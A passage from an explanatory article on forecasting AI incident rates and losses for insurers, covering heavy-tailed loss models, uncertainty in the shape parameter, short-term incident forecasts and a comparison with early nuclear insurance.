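| 0.3 | Once in 500 years | Once in 8 years |
| 0.7 | Once in 8 years | 2.5 a year |

If the true shape were 0.7, an estimate from fifty losses with known amounts would have a standard error of about 0.24 and a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.2. Both rows of the table are consistent with that range.

Heavy-tailed models set no upper limit on losses, and some critics object that real losses are finite. In the example with a shape of 0.7, capping every loss at $1 billion would reduce today's expected loss above the threshold by only about 8 percent, so the cap matters less than the shape. A cap matters more to an insurer whose contracts limit each claim to a few million dollars. That insurer can ignore most of the tail and concentrate on how often claims occur.

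### Which forecasts are usable

The model works best for familiar harms over a few months, such as collisions per million miles or fabricated citations per thousand legal documents. Over four months, the uncertainty in b at most doubles the forecast in the table above. Growth in use often has a larger effect than the change in the rate per task. At the rate in Trout and colleagues' index, use rises by about 65 percent in four months, while the rate per task in the invented example rises by 41 percent. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers tie premiums to how much AI a customer uses, which makes sense whether b is positive or negative.

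A short-term forecast is also useful when it is wrong, because a large error can prompt staff to look for a cause. If a company expects 30 incidents in a quarter and logs 60, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and staff can check whether use, reporting or the system has changed. To plan further ahead, the company can calculate the staffing or reserves it would need after 10, 20 and 30 more points of capability without committing to dates, much as engineers use rainfall estimates by degree of warming. The range for 30 points is so wide that it is better for testing a plan than for setting a budget.

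Switching the covariate from date to capability leaves two problems unsolved. Raw counts from news databases cannot show whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous per use. The model also cannot give a credible return period for a catastrophe, because that would require extrapolating a tail that hasn't been measured, possibly for a kind of failure that has never happened.

Insurers have previously priced rare disasters without a long record of them. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers estimated the frequency of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The estimate in a government report from the same period was one in 20,000. Those insurers could inspect a reactor whose design would hardly change for decades, but the model behind an AI agent may change before the agent's first annual policy expires.
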